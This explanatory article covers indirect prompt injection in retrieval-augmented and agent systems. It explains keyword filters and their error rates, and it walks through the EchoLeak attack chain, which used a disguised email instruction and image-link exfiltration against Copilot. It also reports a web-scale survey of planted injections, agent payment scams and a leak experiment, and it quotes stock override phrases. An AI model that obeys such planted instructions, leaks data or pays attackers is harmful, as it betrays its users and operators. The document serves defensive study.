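# Do hidden instructions still work without obvious wording? Filter evasion in retrieval-augmented systems

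## What a retrieval system reads and what a keyword filter checks

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model then uses the passages to answer. Researchers introduced the technique in 2020, and it has since become common, mainly because it lets a model answer from private, specialised or recent material that its training data did not contain. For example, if a shop changes its returns policy, its chatbot can give the new terms the same day without retraining.

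The same arrangement lets people outside the shop influence the chatbot. Anyone who can add text to the data store, say through a product review, a support ticket or a public web page that the system crawls, may get it in front of the model, and that text may contain an instruction. Operators often screen for such instructions with simple filters that search for telltale wording, such as a bracketed "system note" or the phrase "ignore previous instructions". An attacker can omit this wording. Whether the instruction still works then depends on both what the filter checks and what the model responds to, which are easily confused.

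### From the document store to the prompt

A kitchen equipment shop's document store might include a returns-policy page that gives customers 30 days to send goods back. Well before any customer asks about returns, software cuts the page into passages, usually of a few sentences or paragraphs. Short passages isolate a single fact but can lose the context that explains it, while long ones keep the context but bring in irrelevant material and use up space in the prompt.

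An embedding model, a neural network separate from the one that writes the answers, then turns each passage into a vector: a long list of numbers, computed so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The vectors go into an index. When a customer asks how long they have to return a kettle, the embedding model turns the question into a vector q as well, and the retriever compares q with the vector d of each passage. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them,

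cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The retriever keeps the few passages with the highest scores and drops the rest. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, built a customer-support chatbot of this kind for their tests, with a store of 500 documents, and had it fetch the three best passages for each question. Planted text that misses the top three never reaches the model, so retrieval is itself an obstacle for an attacker.

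Finally, software joins the operator's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the passages and the customer's question into one prompt. The model answers by continuing that text.

### Why instructions and data arrive together

A language model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a likely next token, then another. This process doesn't mark some tokens as commands and others as reference material. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters database code, for example into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the user's input as code. David C argues that prompt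 injection may never have an equivalent protection, because a language model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data that such a protection could enforce.

Developers label the parts of a chat model's prompt with role tags, special tokens that mark the system prompt, the user's message or the output of a tool such as a web search. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and a model has to learn to treat text according to its tag. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well that works. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small model with downloadable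 weights. The probes gave text in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when all tags were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words.

The style of a text can outweigh its label, at least inside the models examined. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak a file, the success rate rose with the level of confusion about roles that the probes measured, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest.

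### Indirect prompt injection and where filters sit

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that someone other than the user or operator places in material the model will read. The payload is the part of the text meant to change the model's behaviour. In David C's example, a job applicant uses hidden text in a CV to instruct a recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate, without ever touching the system. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the reach is wider in a RAG chatbot, because one document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, long after the attacker planted it.

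A filter on the customer's question is no use here, because the attacker's text does not come that way. That leaves three useful positions.

- On entry to the store, a filter can check each document before anyone indexes it. AWS's *Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline*, a post from Amazon's cloud division, gives the reason for doing so: a company that crawls a public website into its knowledge base risks taking in whatever malicious content someone has put there. In its guidance for customers who build knowledge bases, AWS likewise recommends filtering potential injections out of user uploads.
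- After retrieval, a filter can check the handful of passages that are about to enter the prompt. It has to do this for every question, so speed matters. The passage scanner in Ahmed and colleagues' framework took a median of 9.7 milliseconds.
- On the output, a filter can check the answer before the customer gets it. The same framework blocks an answer that closely resembles the confidential system prompt, and escalates one that drifts too far from a reference reply. This works best when the operator knows what a bad answer looks like.

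Filters also differ in how they detect injections. A checklist from the security firm WithSecure compares the main kinds. A keyword filter blocks or flags text that matches a list of words or patterns. It is fast, and anyone can see what triggered it. A trained detector is a small model that has learned from examples to score how likely a text is to be an injection. It can catch some phrasings that are on no list, but it can also depend on familiar wording, as a keyword filter does. A judge is a general language model that an operator asks whether a text contains an injection. It costs more per passage, and because it reads the attacker's words, it may be vulnerable to injection too.

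### Four documents and one rule

Suppose the shop installs a keyword filter after retrieval. The filter blocks any passage containing a square bracket followed by the words "system note". That string is a marker, an obvious sign that a piece of text is an instruction to an AI. Stock override phrases are also markers.

Rules like this exist. The source code of aidaemon, an open-source program, contains patterns for bracketed system tags, and replaces a phrase announcing new instructions with a notice that it has filtered the content. In *Prompt Injection via Telegram pipeline*, a support question, someone running the personal-assistant software OpenClaw describes a fake bracketed system block that turned up twice in one day in incoming messages, and asks whether to block the pattern. (The assistant had recognised the block as fake and ignored it.)

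In the shop example, the attacker wants answers about returns to end with the word "teal", which is harmless and easy to check. Four documents pass the filter.

| Document | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marked request | The returns policy, with a bracketed system note asking for "teal" at the end of the answer | Blocked, correctly |
| Unmarked request | The same policy, with the same request as an ordinary sentence in the policy's own style | Passed |
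| Security manual | Advice to shop staff that quotes the bracketed marker to show them what to look out for | Blocked, a false alarm |
| False document | A returns policy that gives customers 10 days instead of 30 | Passed |

The sentence in the unmarked request is an unmarked instruction, which is a payload that asks for something in the style of the surrounding document, without any marker. The keyword filter can't distinguish it from ordinary text about returns. An output filter would also struggle to catch it, because "teal" at the end of a correct answer leaks nothing and breaks no content rule.

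The false document contains no instructions, only an untrue statement for the model to repeat, so even a perfect instruction detector would let it through. Distinguishing it from the real policy requires knowing the shop's actual terms, which can't be learned from the document's phrasing. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a related point about well-developed attacks in general, that detecting them becomes the same problem as detecting a lie, "often without necessary context".

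Real pages that would trigger false alarms like the one on the security manual are easy to find. In a post that quotes the best-known override phrase, David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because an attacker can reword them in endless ways. OpenClaw's documentation page *Prompt injection* lists several more phrases as red flags. If a company loaded both pages into a store for its security staff and filtered out documents containing override phrases, it would lose some of its most relevant material.

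Two rates describe these errors. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of real attacks that a filter lets through. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless texts that it flags:

miss rate = attacks passed / all attacks

false-alarm rate = harmless texts flagged / all harmless texts

In the shop example, the filter passes two of the three planted texts, a miss rate of two thirds. If the genuine returns policy and the security manual both count as harmless texts, the filter flags one of the two, a false-alarm rate of one half. Neither rate means much with so few documents, but at any scale it matters what each rate is a fraction of. If a store of 100,000 passages contains 100 planted ones, a filter with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 1% flags 80 planted passages and 999 harmless ones. About 93% of its alarms are then false.

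A false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless texts the tester chooses. Ahmed and colleagues report a rate of 4.8% for their full framework, but they measured it on ordinary customer questions. It therefore doesn't measure how often the passage scanner would reject a legitimate document that discusses injections.

### Necessary features

The four results follow from how two sets overlap. Let E be the set of texts that produce the effect the attacker wants, and F the set of texts with the feature that the filter checks. The filter misses nothing only if every text in E is also in F, meaning that the feature is necessary for the effect. It raises no false alarms only if every text in F is harmful. The bracketed marker fails both conditions if the unmarked request works, and it might well work because no component of the pipeline uses the bracket to decide whether to act on a request. The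 model responds to the request itself, which the bracket at most makes more persuasive.

An attack sometimes does need the feature that a filter checks for, and OpenClaw's documentation describes one such case. Some self-hosted model servers convert certain literal strings in a web page or email into the structural tokens that open a new turn in the conversation, which lets an attacker forge a boundary between roles. OpenClaw strips the common strings from outside content before it reaches the model. This particular forgery needs such a string, so the filter can block it, provided its list covers the strings that the server recognises. According to the documentation, this "closes one specific tokenizer-layer bypass" and does not replace restrictions on what the assistant may do.

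*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a security-hardened version of OpenClaw. Its sanitiser, code that cleans untrusted text before it enters a prompt, replaces control characters, removes invisible characters and those that reverse the direction of text, and adds a visible tag to any line that begins with a role name and a colon, so that the line looks like quoted material. A companion function reports override phrases in capital letters. These are sensible precautions against text that hides from human reviewers or imitates the layout of a conversation. But the sanitiser would not change the shop's unmarked request or the false document, and its role-label rule would miss the bracketed system note because that line begins with a bracket.

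Metere calls complete defence against prompt injection an open research problem. The software comes with 356 tests, all of which pass, and some cover prompt injection. But the whole suite runs in about a second and needs only a standard JavaScript installation. Tests of that sort can confirm what the code does to a string, but not what a language model then does with it. Ye and colleagues' experiment with the missing tags is a reason to doubt that neutralising a label makes the text beneath it harmless.

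### Whether the unmarked request works

None of this proves that the plain sentence in the returns policy will make the model end an answer with "teal". That has to be tested, using the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model carries out the payload's instruction) rather than the miss rate. A filter can miss a text that the model then ignores, in which case the miss does no harm.

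Some unmarked instructions do work. The passage scanner of Ahmed and colleagues works much like the shop's filter, using a list of patterns for override phrases and for attempts to give the model a new role. Combined with their checks on questions and answers, it reduced the average attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3% on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, all far less capable than current models. Of the 32 attacks that still succeeded, eight were soft instructions in retrieved documents, such as an FAQ entry ending in a parenthetical remark that suggested a different style of response. These eight contained none of the explicit commands on the scanner's list. The success rate of soft instructions can't be calculated from these eight cases, because the error analysis doesn't report how many others the framework stopped or the models ignored.

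The marker could either hurt or help the attacker. It could hurt by making the attack easier to recognise. Ye and colleagues gave several models a web page containing a fake user command to leak a file, and most obeyed in 0 to 2% of trials, though gpt-oss-20b obeyed in 26%. They suspect that models resist such attacks largely because they have memorised familiar ones. If they are right, a request that doesn't resemble a known attack could succeed more often. On the other hand, a plain sentence in a returns policy lacks whatever authority a system note would have given it, and an attack's success can depend heavily on its wording. When Ye and colleagues rephrased planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

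A marker filter's usefulness therefore depends on how much more often the same request succeeds against the same model with the marker than without it, which the filter's error rates don't measure. If the marked request works in 60 trials out of 100 and the plain one in 50, blocking every marker lowers the attacker's success rate by a sixth. If the plain one works in only 5, even a crude rule about brackets lowers that rate by more than nine tenths.

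## EchoLeak: an email written as if to its human reader

In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, a product in everyday commercial use, leak a company's private data. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Aim worded the email's instruction for Copilot as a request to the employee who received it, and it got past the classifier Microsoft used to catch prompt injections.

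Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches that person's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history, and passes what it finds to a language model, which in early 2025 was a version of GPT-4. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the incident, reports that more than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024. Only a company's own staff can ask its Copilot questions, but anyone can email them and so add text to the mailboxes it searches.

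### Discovery, repair and severity

Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, said in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that the team had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, found further problems in May, and completed the repair on its own servers that month. Aim waited to publish until 11 June, the day Microsoft released an advisory for CVE-2025-32711. Gruss thought five months was a very long time for such a repair and attributed the delay partly to the novelty of the flaw, which Aim had to explain to the relevant teams at Microsoft.

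The public record of the vulnerability, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), contains two severity scores. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated it 7.5 (high). Both judged that an attacker would need no account and that the loss of confidentiality would be high. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft also counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk to data integrity. The scores reflect how serious an attack would be and what an attacker needs to begin one, and neither is based on a count of attempts.

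Nobody has reported a victim. Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the problem before it affected any customers, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence that anyone had been targeted, although Copilot's default settings had left most organisations exposed. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so outsiders largely have to rely on the company's account.

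### How the email passed the classifier

Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection a "cross-prompt injection attack", and Copilot had a trained detector meant to stop such texts before they reached the model. Aim, which discovered EchoLeak, reported that the detector was easy to evade (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). Aim phrased the instructions as though they were for the email's recipient and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot.

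Outsiders don't know exactly what the classifier responds to. If it looked for signs that a text was addressed to an AI, the attack could omit them and still work. Copilot's model can act on a sentence without first working out whom it addresses, and either a person or a model could follow a request to gather some information and present it in a certain way.

Unmarked instructions are especially hard to detect in email, because so much ordinary work email asks the reader to do something. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, measured this difficulty in a public contest run by Microsoft and others. The 839 participants wrote emails intended to make a simulated assistant send a message that its user had not asked for. One winning entry read like a hurried note from a colleague with an angry boss. The organisers set their detectors to flag fewer than 5% of the harmless texts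 in a calibration set, and the text classifiers then caught only 60 to 68% of the attacks.

A judge, by contrast, caught 99.4% of them. This suggests that such emails differ from ordinary ones in ways a more capable detector can pick up. Ravia called detection of the Aim email inherently difficult "though not completely unattainable".

Ravia blames the miss on too few realistic training examples, because injections can use so many topics, tones and languages. This is plausible, since a detector trained on known techniques may do poorly on a style it hasn't met. Microsoft (2025) says it trains Prompt Shields, the injection classifier it offers to customers, on known techniques and keeps updating it for new ones. But Aim didn't publish a comparison of the same email with and without a mention of Copilot, which would test Ravia's explanation. Reddy and Gujral state that a crude override phrase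 would have set off the classifier, but they worked only from public material and ran no experiments. The demonstration shows that this email passed, but not which change of wording would have stopped it.

In Ravia's view, the email's one telltale feature was that it came from outside the company yet asked for information beyond its own contents, such as other documents and earlier messages. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation". It is closer to necessary for data theft than any form of address is, because a thief has to direct the model to information the thief doesn't already have.

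As the only test in a filter, though, it would flag legitimate email, because customers and suppliers often write in to ask for information. It would also miss the kitchen shop's planted request for the word "teal", which asks for no data. Aim sells a guardrail based on the idea, but Ravia gives neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate for it.

### The five conditions

Getting past the classifier was only one of the things that had to go right for the attacker.

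1. The email had to arrive. It could come from any address, and it contained only text, with no malicious attachment for a virus scanner to find. Reddy and Gujral simply assume that the spam filter let it in.
2. The classifier had to miss it.
3. Copilot had to retrieve it when the employee asked about something else. Aim wrote one long email covering many routine office subjects, such as leave and the induction of new staff, so that some passage of it would match many different questions.
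4. The model had to comply. It had to pick out sensitive information from the material in its prompt and write it into the answer in the form that the email requested. The email also asked it not to name the email as a source, so that the employee wouldn't learn where the instruction came from.
5. The data had to get out. Copilot's answer included an image whose web address contained the stolen information. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, and the request carried the information to the attacker's server.

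Two controls should have prevented the last step. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and a browser policy limited which sites its page could load images from. But the link filter didn't recognise every way of writing a link, and an approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request.

Much of Aim's report is about this route for getting data out. In the first working version, the employee had to click a link. A later version removed the click but required the employee to have accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site, and only the final version needed neither. The disguised wording, which a keyword filter would have checked, seems to have been among the easier parts of the attack.

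The final version was "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link, though they still had to use Copilot. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* points out that in Aim's video, the victim asks Copilot about a subject that the attacker's email mentions. Aim reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no retrieval rate.

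Aim's accounts also conflict on whether a customer could have stopped the attack at this point. According to Aim Security's question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, organisations could configure Copilot to ignore email from outside. Ravia reports that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. If the setting existed and worked, the default was the problem, and a company could have protected itself by changing it, but Copilot would then have been unable to answer questions about customers' emails.

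### How often the chain holds

The probability that one email leads to a leak is the product of five probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier conditions have held:

P(leak) = P(arrives) × P(undetected) × P(retrieved) × P(obeyed) × P(data gets out)

Aim's demonstration shows that none of the five was zero in the deployed product. This refutes the beliefs that an instruction needs a marker to work and that a large vendor's trained classifier will reliably stop an instruction without one. Microsoft had to fix the flaw whether the attack worked every time or one time in fifty.

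Ravia reports no number of attempts and no success rate for the whole chain or any part of it, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would work. As an invented example, suppose that the email arrives 90% of the time, the classifier misses it half the time, Copilot retrieves it for 20% of employees, the model follows its instructions half the time, and the data gets out in 90% of the remaining cases. The attack would then succeed about 4% of the time. An employee who received one such email would probably be safe, but an attacker who sent it to 1,000 employees could expect around 40 leaks.

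The five numbers can also change with the wording, so they can't be estimated separately and treated as fixed. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest, emails that the defences detected were substantially more likely to make the assistant send the message than emails that went undetected. One likely reason is that blunt commands are easier both to follow and to detect, so disguising an instruction may help it get past the defences but make the assistant less likely to follow it.

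Most attempts in the contest failed. Of about 208,000 distinct texts submitted, roughly 29,000 made the assistant send a message, and only about 3,000 did so while also evading the defence in place. These figures don't give a success rate for EchoLeak, because many submissions were experiments by people who faced no penalty for failing, and the contest used GPT-4o-mini and a small open-weight model, not Copilot.

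EchoLeak also doesn't show how much an obvious marker would have helped or hurt, because Aim had no reason to send a second email with one and count how often the model obeyed each email.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Each product had what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and some way of sending data out. Since these attacks have worked on so many products, EchoLeak's success was probably not a lucky accident, but these cases don't show how often the attacks succeed on any one product.

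### What Microsoft changed

In its advisory, as copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft says that it has fully mitigated the vulnerability and that users don't need to do anything, but it doesn't name the component it changed. Reddy and Gujral report at second hand that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft has reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications in some contexts.

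If those reports are right, the fix mainly removed the fifth condition, the route out. That would fit the approach Microsoft described in its post a month after the disclosure. The company distinguishes probabilistic defences, which lower the chance of an attack, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. It classes its classifier as probabilistic and says it does not rely on blocking every injection. To prevent leaks, it prefers to close the known routes by which data can leave, and it says it did this after a researcher reported an earlier leak through images.

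Because the chance of a leak is a product of probabilities, reducing the classifier's miss rate from 50% to 10% would cut the number of leaks by four fifths, at least until attackers found new wording. Closing the exit stops all leaks from emails that depend on it, however well written they are. But there is no public evidence that the classifier would now catch an email in the same style, or that the model would refuse to act on it. The employee's mailbox still receives outside email, and part of Copilot's purpose is to answer questions about it.

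An attacker who finds another way to send data out can therefore reuse the rest of the approach. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a 2026 write-up by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes one. Rehberger planted instructions in a shared Word document. When the user typed a simple greeting, Copilot looked up a private email and leaked its contents through a different kind of automatic web request. Rehberger reported this to Microsoft in October 2025, and the company finished fixing it in March 2026. He considers the outgoing channel the only part of such a system that is "realistically enforceable", which is why most protections focus on where data may go.

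Three months later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another way, since fixed, of stealing data through Copilot. The attack began when the user clicked a link, so there was no planted email for a classifier to check.

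## A keyword search of more than a billion web pages

Specialists who had spent months studying one product created the EchoLeak email. To find out what other people plant, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web pages for known injection phrases. They confirmed 15,387 injections, nearly all of which were commands for the model to override its instructions. The result supports the use of keyword filters, but the search could find only texts containing a listed phrase, so it can't show how many planted instructions on the web use other wording.

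### How the search worked

Most of the pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies a large part of the web every month. The researchers processed about half of the October 2025 edition, about 200 tebibytes from 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They added 3,346 results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers, to reach sites that nobody links to. The researchers searched both services only for results containing one of their phrases, so these additions weren't a random sample.

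The researchers rejected trained detectors because they would have needed too much computation. A detector would have had to process all 200 tebibytes, or about 55 trillion tokens at a rule-of-thumb four characters per token. A keyword search needs much less computation. The researchers used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which combines all the phrases into one structure and checks for them in a single pass, so a longer list hardly slows it down. Collecting the data took about four weeks on 50 parallel workers.

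The researchers started the list with phrases from earlier papers, industry reports and published demonstrations. They identified recurring patterns, such as telling a model to disregard its instructions, giving it a new role or asking for confidential context, and swapped in alternatives for each part. A pattern with ten possible verbs, five adjectives and six nouns yields 300 phrases. After removing duplicates, they had 3,963 "indicators". The list therefore covers an attacker who writes "commands" where the stock phrase has "instructions", but not one who abandons the pattern, as Aim did.

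The same phrases turn up in tutorials and news stories about prompt injection, so two reviewers judged whether each match served as an instruction to an AI or only described one. They grouped matches with the same phrase, surroundings and position so that they could judge many copies at once. The exception was matches in HTTP response headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends before the page. The reviewers counted all of these as real, reasoning that such a phrase was unlikely to get there by accident.

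### Precision and false alarms

The search produced 31,206 matches, of which 15,387 were injections, a precision of 49%. On Common Crawl alone, precision was 43% (12,075 of 27,860).

Both figures include the 7,887 header matches, which nobody reviewed. Without them, 7,500 of the remaining 23,319 matches were real, or 32%. That figure is more useful to someone who runs a document store, which normally holds the text of pages but not their headers.

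The filter flagged 20,350 of the 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages, and the reviewers found injections on 9,676 of them. The other 10,674 were false alarms, about nine per million pages searched. Confirmed injections were about as rare, at eight per million, so false alarms made up about half of the flagged pages even though the filter seldom raised one.

Many of these false alarms were probably like the kitchen shop's security manual. In its own scan of Common Crawl, published in April 2026, Google found that most simple pattern matches were harmless, many of them in research papers, educational posts and security articles.

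### What people had planted

More than half of the injections were in places that a retrieval system would probably never index.

| Location | Confirmed injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP response headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| Ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 30% |
| Structured data for search engines | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments in the page's code | 675 | 4% |
| Page metadata, such as link-preview text | 221 | 1% |

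About 70% of the injections were in headers, structured data, comments or metadata, which browsers don't normally display in the page. In January 2026 the researchers reopened the pages with injections in ordinary elements and found that about a third of those injections had gone. Of the 2,939 that remained, 2,703 were hidden by styling, most often by giving the text a colour close to the background, covering it with another element or placing it outside the visible area.

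Only 13 of the injections were requests for secrets. The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to spoil an AI's output, usually by asking for random numbers or endless repetition. A further group of 4,093 told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. Promotions for a product, a website or a job candidate appeared in 1,521. Some injections belong to more than one group. Since 78% were in a site's own content, many of the writers were probably website owners who objected to AI scrapers. The attacker in the kitchen shop example, who plants text in someone else's store, is more like the people who wrote the 20% found on platforms run by others.

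The writers also copied heavily. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the texts into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of all injections. The most common template had 3,504 copies. A single host contained 2,180 injections, so the 15,387 injections came from far fewer separate decisions to plant one.

In 99% of cases, the text told the model to override its current task. Khodayari and colleagues contrast this with "subtle persuasion" and advise defenders to look for override patterns first. But they built their search list from known attack phrases, with instruction override as one of the main patterns, so the search would have returned a high share of overrides even if other kinds of injection were common on the web. They acknowledge that their findings describe only the injections they found and don't rule out less explicit ones.

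### How often models obeyed

To test whether the injections worked, the researchers picked 100 different ones at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms: plain text, HTML code, the raw server response with its headers, and a snapshot of the displayed page's structure. They checked all 5,200 answers by hand and found that the model had followed the injection in 81 (1.6%).

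Models followed the hidden instructions in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML or snapshots, and 0.2% with raw responses. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to the code that makes the instructions invisible on the page. In HTML, that code is a clue to the model that something is wrong. Conversion to plain text removes the code and leaves a sentence that looks like any other. Errors also account for part of the difference, because HTML and raw responses were often too long for the model. Errors ended 20% of the HTML runs and 26% of the raw response runs.

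Plain text is the most relevant form for RAG, because software usually extracts a page's text before cutting it into passages. In this form, the three smallest models followed the injected instructions in 8% of runs, and the other groups did so in 2.4 to 3.4%. These rates may have been higher for injections that reached the model. Text extraction normally drops comments and never includes headers, so if the sample contained injections from those places, the model couldn't have followed them.

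The two closed models, including GPT-5.4, pointed out the injection in 25% of their runs, compared with 5% for the small models. This fits Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models resist familiar attacks because they have memorised them. But all 100 test texts contained a known phrase, so the experiment can't show whether unfamiliar wording would have succeeded more often. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction but still followed it.

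### The unknown miss rate

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound on explicit, text-based injections. They list what the search may have missed: implicit or disguised wording, languages other than English, phrases that nobody had recorded, text inside images, and pages that a site shows only to AI agents. If m is the search's miss rate, then

total = found / (1 − m).

The Common Crawl search found 12,075 injections. Its miss rate is unknown, so the table tries four invented values.

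| Assumed miss rate | Estimated total | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13,417 | 1,342 |
| 50% | 24,150 | 12,075 |
| 90% | 120,750 | 108,675 |
| 99% | 1,207,500 | 1,195,425 |

All four totals are consistent with the same search result. The count doesn't determine the share of unmarked instructions either. If the search caught every marked injection and no unmarked ones, that share would equal the miss rate, which is unknown.

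In principle, researchers could estimate the miss rate by examining a random sample of the pages that matched no phrase. But if the true miss rate is 90% and each missed injection is on a separate page, only about one unmatched page in 11,000 would contain an injection. A reviewer would have to read about 110,000 pages to find ten. A trained detector could do the first pass, but with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag 1,100 harmless pages along with those ten. Khodayari and colleagues expect the same difficulty.

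Google's scan leaves the same gap because it also began with a search for common phrases. The company's Gemini model then classified the matches, and people checked the results. These later stages remove false alarms but can't recover a page that the search missed. Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but its method "might miss uncommon signatures", so the figure describes a trend in recognisable injections.

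### Payment scams and phishing emails

Two security companies described attacks later in 2026 that went after money, and not all of them seem to have used a marker.

In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two fraudulent websites. One posed as documentation for a Python library. Text outside the visible area presented buying a $3 licence as a routine step in fixing an error, and structured data repeated the offer with a payment link. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, set no spending limit, and tested it in a sandbox with each of 26 models. The agent made the payment with four of them, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemini family.

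Zscaler mentions no override phrase on this site. The payload relied on the false claim that the error required a licence, and the visible page offered human developers the same purchase. This is close to an unmarked instruction, although the hidden text may have addressed AI agents openly. Mascellino (2026), in a news report with the same title as Zscaler's, writes that it told "any AI agent on a coding task" to buy the key. If Zscaler's description is complete, a filter for override phrases would have let the page through.

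The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text did contain a marker, a stock request to ignore previous directions, followed by an instruction for AI systems to rank the fake site first. Two of the 26 models classified the site as genuine, each in a different set-up. None did so when Zscaler supplied the real DeBank site for comparison.

The four failures on one site and two on the other don't show that attackers do better without a marker, because the tests differed. One measured whether an agent would pay and the other whether it would trust an address, and the agent had different tools in each. The fake DeBank site also named the real company's domain as its publisher, which might have misled the two models even without an injected instruction.

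In October, the email-security company Barracuda reported phishing emails aimed at both a person and that person's AI assistant. According to Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026), one message looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment for the human. If the recipient overlooked the message, hidden text could make the assistant present it as legitimate or urgent.

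Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden block instructing the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority action in its summary. Neither Mascellino nor Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, mentions an override phrase in this example, although Barracuda warns that injections can also instruct an assistant to ignore its earlier directions. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and neither account reports how often an assistant obeyed. Arntz points out that hidden text may never reach the model, depending on how the tool extracts the email.

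### Keyword filters as a first layer

A company that loads web pages into a document store will encounter the copied phrases, however many other injections there are. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* lists "ignore previous instructions" first among the common triggers that the security company Forcepoint found in April 2026. Google saw few advanced attacks on the web and many that looked like experiments or pranks. A list of phrases can block much of this material at almost no cost, and the operator can remove any phrase that causes problems.

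The keyword filter flags few enough pages that a second check is practical. On a collection like Common Crawl, an operator using the researchers' list would send about 17 pages per million to a judge or a human reviewer, who could release the tutorials and news stories. The operator would keep most of the filter's benefit without losing legitimate documents.

The size of that benefit depends on the model behind the filter. Most models in the 5,200 runs ignored most of the injections, so the filter mainly removes attempts that would have failed anyway. It helps more when an operator feeds plain text to a small model, where injections succeeded in about one in twelve runs.

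Such a filter also has to run on cleaned text. Barracuda found attackers hiding instructions with encoded data and zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. One of these characters in the middle of a stock phrase prevents an exact match, even though a model may still process the phrase correctly. Barracuda recommends removing invisible characters and hidden elements before the content reaches an AI system. It also recommends checking for override language as one layer of defense among several, and having a person approve any payment or change to a supplier's details.

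## The Framing Gap experiment: one request in different wordings

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) compares obvious and ordinary wordings of the same request, using web pages that try to make an AI agent leak a secret. Aim had reported on a single email, and Khodayari and colleagues could find only texts that contained a listed phrase, so neither made this comparison. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, leaked the secret in none of 200 trials with obvious wording, but in 40% of trials when the page presented the leak as a routine technical requirement. However, when Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new pages along the same lines, all of them failed.

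### The test agent

The agent is a language model that summarises a web page. Its prompt contains the page, a session token (a string that normally identifies a logged-in user) and a policy. The policy forbids the agent from revealing the token to the user or sending it anywhere except to one trusted address. The attacker controls only the text of the page and doesn't know the token.

The agent decides once whether to finish or to call a tool that posts data to a web address. A trial counts as a leak if the token goes to any address other than the trusted one, or appears in the agent's reply. Nothing can really leak, because the tool only records what it receives and the token is a made-up string that unlocks nothing.

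Each trial used a matched pair of pages, one clean and one poisoned. An attack counted as successful only if the model kept the token secret with the clean page and leaked it with the poisoned one, which excludes leaks that would have happened anyway. The models ran at a setting that adds some randomness to their output, so the same page could succeed in one trial and fail in the next.

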